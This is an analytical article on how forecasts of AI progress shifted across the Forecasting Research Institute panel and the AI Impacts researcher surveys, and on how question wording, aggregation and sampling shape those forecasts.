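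The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Four months of debate in 2022 had produced no similar convergence, though the people and questions were different. The superforecasters in the later panel may have reacted to better AI systems, or to the institute's September 2025 report, which showed that superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress had been too low. We can't tell which, because every panelist lived through both.

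On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2047, three years before the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public said 2037. These forecasts are some evidence against the idea that superforecasters can't stop expecting little change. They may strongly expect little change on unfamiliar subjects only until they have seen enough results.

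The experts' answers about time horizons imply a sharp slowdown. They expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, more than double its level in April, and then to take another three to four years to reach eight hours. Anthropic's Mythos was already at 3.1 hours in May. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would reach eight hours in about October 2026, and even if it doubled every seven months, it would do so by about February 2027.

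These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps few individual experts hold exactly this combination of views. Some may also have reasonably doubted that METR could measure such long tasks. But a forecaster who extended either trend would have given a date about three years earlier than the experts' median. If METR measures an 80% horizon of eight hours by early 2027, the experts will have underestimated progress, as the tournament participants did, even after a year of revising their forecasts towards faster progress.

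### A question about the panel that people took for a question about AI

The panel's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, in the same terms as the survey of economists' growth forecasts. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Two readers noticed that the question had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

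Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. Her best forecast of the share of panelists is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

A reader who took this 36% as her probability of rapid progress would overestimate it by more than half. The reader can't work out her actual probability from her answer without knowing what she thinks of the other panelists.

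Many people probably didn't do this calculation and just gave their own probability. The scenario descriptions were several pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question. The published average therefore mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It also replied that other evidence supported each of its main findings. Both points are fair, but only a few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress as a whole, so people were most likely to quote this result. One critic suggested asking experts first for the probability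 of the scenario and then separately for the panel's vote, which would show readers what the experts believed and still give the institute a forecast it could score.

The other critic thought the scenarios pushed answers towards faster progress. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can unload a dishwasher, and there was no slower option. The institute replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so anyone expecting less could choose "slow". That gives those panelists an answer to choose, but a list that begins with household robots could still change what people consider normal.

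### How far AI researchers' dates moved

The research group AI Impacts has asked similar questions since 2016, in surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It mainly asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives each a 50% chance.

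| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 figure for occupations, 122 years away, comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026.

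Researchers' forecast of when AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two the year before, but found that this had no notable effect on the answers. The shift therefore came from researchers changing their minds, or at least from similar researchers giving different answers a year later.

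They changed their minds much less about particular tasks. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, 21 moved earlier and 11 later. The average shift was one year. The year by which they gave every task a 10% chance also moved only two years, from 2029 to 2027.

If researchers had learned that AI was improving faster, we might expect their dates for specific tasks to move substantially too. Those tasks were mostly less than ten years away, so a smaller shift would make sense, but one year in ten is a much smaller proportion than 13 years in 38. The 2023 change therefore looks partly like a new general impression of AI, which affected the vague and distant question most. That impression could still be correct, since a person can reasonably see that AI is becoming more general without knowing which task it will be able to do next.

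Some specific forecasts already look too late. In 2023 the researchers estimated that AI was 22 years away from proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. By October 2026 mathematicians had 722 new AI manuscripts to go through. They may reject some, but it would be surprising if it took until 2045 for one to be good enough for a top journal.

### How much the wording changes the answer

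In 2023, researchers expected to wait almost 70 years longer for machines that could do every occupation than for machines that could do every task. That gap is larger than any change in the forecast dates. The two forecasts seem inconsistent, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation as well.

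AI Impacts doesn't know why, but Grace and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. People may also think of physical work when they imagine an occupation, or consider whether employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only about what would be feasible.

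Thinking about actual jobs could make people more realistic, by reminding them of everything a surgeon does besides cutting, or too pessimistic, by making them look for reasons why a job is hard. We can't tell from the survey which it does. An experiment could test the effect by giving some researchers the list of jobs before the question about tasks.

The survey also asked about the same milestone in two ways. Half of the participants saw fixed probabilities and gave years, such as the year by which they thought the chance would be 50%. The other half saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave probabilities. For machines that could do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. AI Impacts gave the two equal weight, since nobody knows which is more accurate.

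Every edition used the same mix of question wordings, so the wording can't explain why the date moved between them. But the 2047 date partly reflects AI Impacts' decision to give the two wordings equal weight. The fixed-probability answers alone would have given 2040, and the fixed-year answers alone 2057. Even 2057 was only 34 years away, compared with the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022.

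A survey's combined forecast also depends on how the answers are aggregated. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps involve judgment. Suppose three researchers give AI a 60%, 50% and 5% chance of arriving by 2040. The middle researcher's median date is 2040, but the average chance is only 38%, so the averaged forecast reaches 50% later. Neither method is wrong, but one measures the middle researcher's forecast and the other measures the group's average probability.

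Respondents may also pay too little attention to the definitions in surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey on when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecast was 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts found in 2016 and 2022 for the much harder standard of doing every task better than anyone.

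A very different definition does seem to matter. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the researchers, 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. The Cybernews standard is far lower than the one behind AI Impacts' 2042 forecast, and its sample is small, so the gap between the two results is weak evidence of a sudden collapse in timelines.

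Who replies is another source of uncertainty. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. These biases could push the forecast date in opposite directions. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to master every task 11 years earlier than the others, so even a modest change in who answers could move the result.

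### What would count as a gain in accuracy

The panels and surveys have all moved towards predicting faster progress. That was a sensible response to a real error, since most of the AI forecasts that can be checked so far were too low. But we can't tell from this whether the new dates are accurate, because an underestimate of next year's test scores can't be converted into a number of years until AGI. The researchers who said 2042 could have moved too little, too far or about the right amount.

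Good short-run forecasters aren't an obvious guide to the distant future either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views about catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The comparison concerned risk, not the date of AGI, but it gives no support for copying the long-run views of the best short-run forecasters.

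The monthly panel could show improvement more directly if the institute compared each year's forecasts about AI with a simple extension of the trend at the time. If panelists were less accurate than the trend in 2025 and more accurate in 2027, that would be evidence that they had learned something about AI. If their forecasts rose but were still less accurate than the trend, they would only have been reacting to past progress. It would also help to include questions on which AI might disappoint, such as running a business, because a panel that raised every forecast would look more accurate on fast-moving benchmarks without getting better at predicting which benchmarks would move fast.

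The choice of questions also affects how much people can learn. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

One of the tournament's questions shows why it is hard to tell which group had better judgment. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts, only five of whom answered, gave it 9%. If he does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. The most likely outcome is that he won't, and that would be almost no evidence either way, because it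 would favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1.
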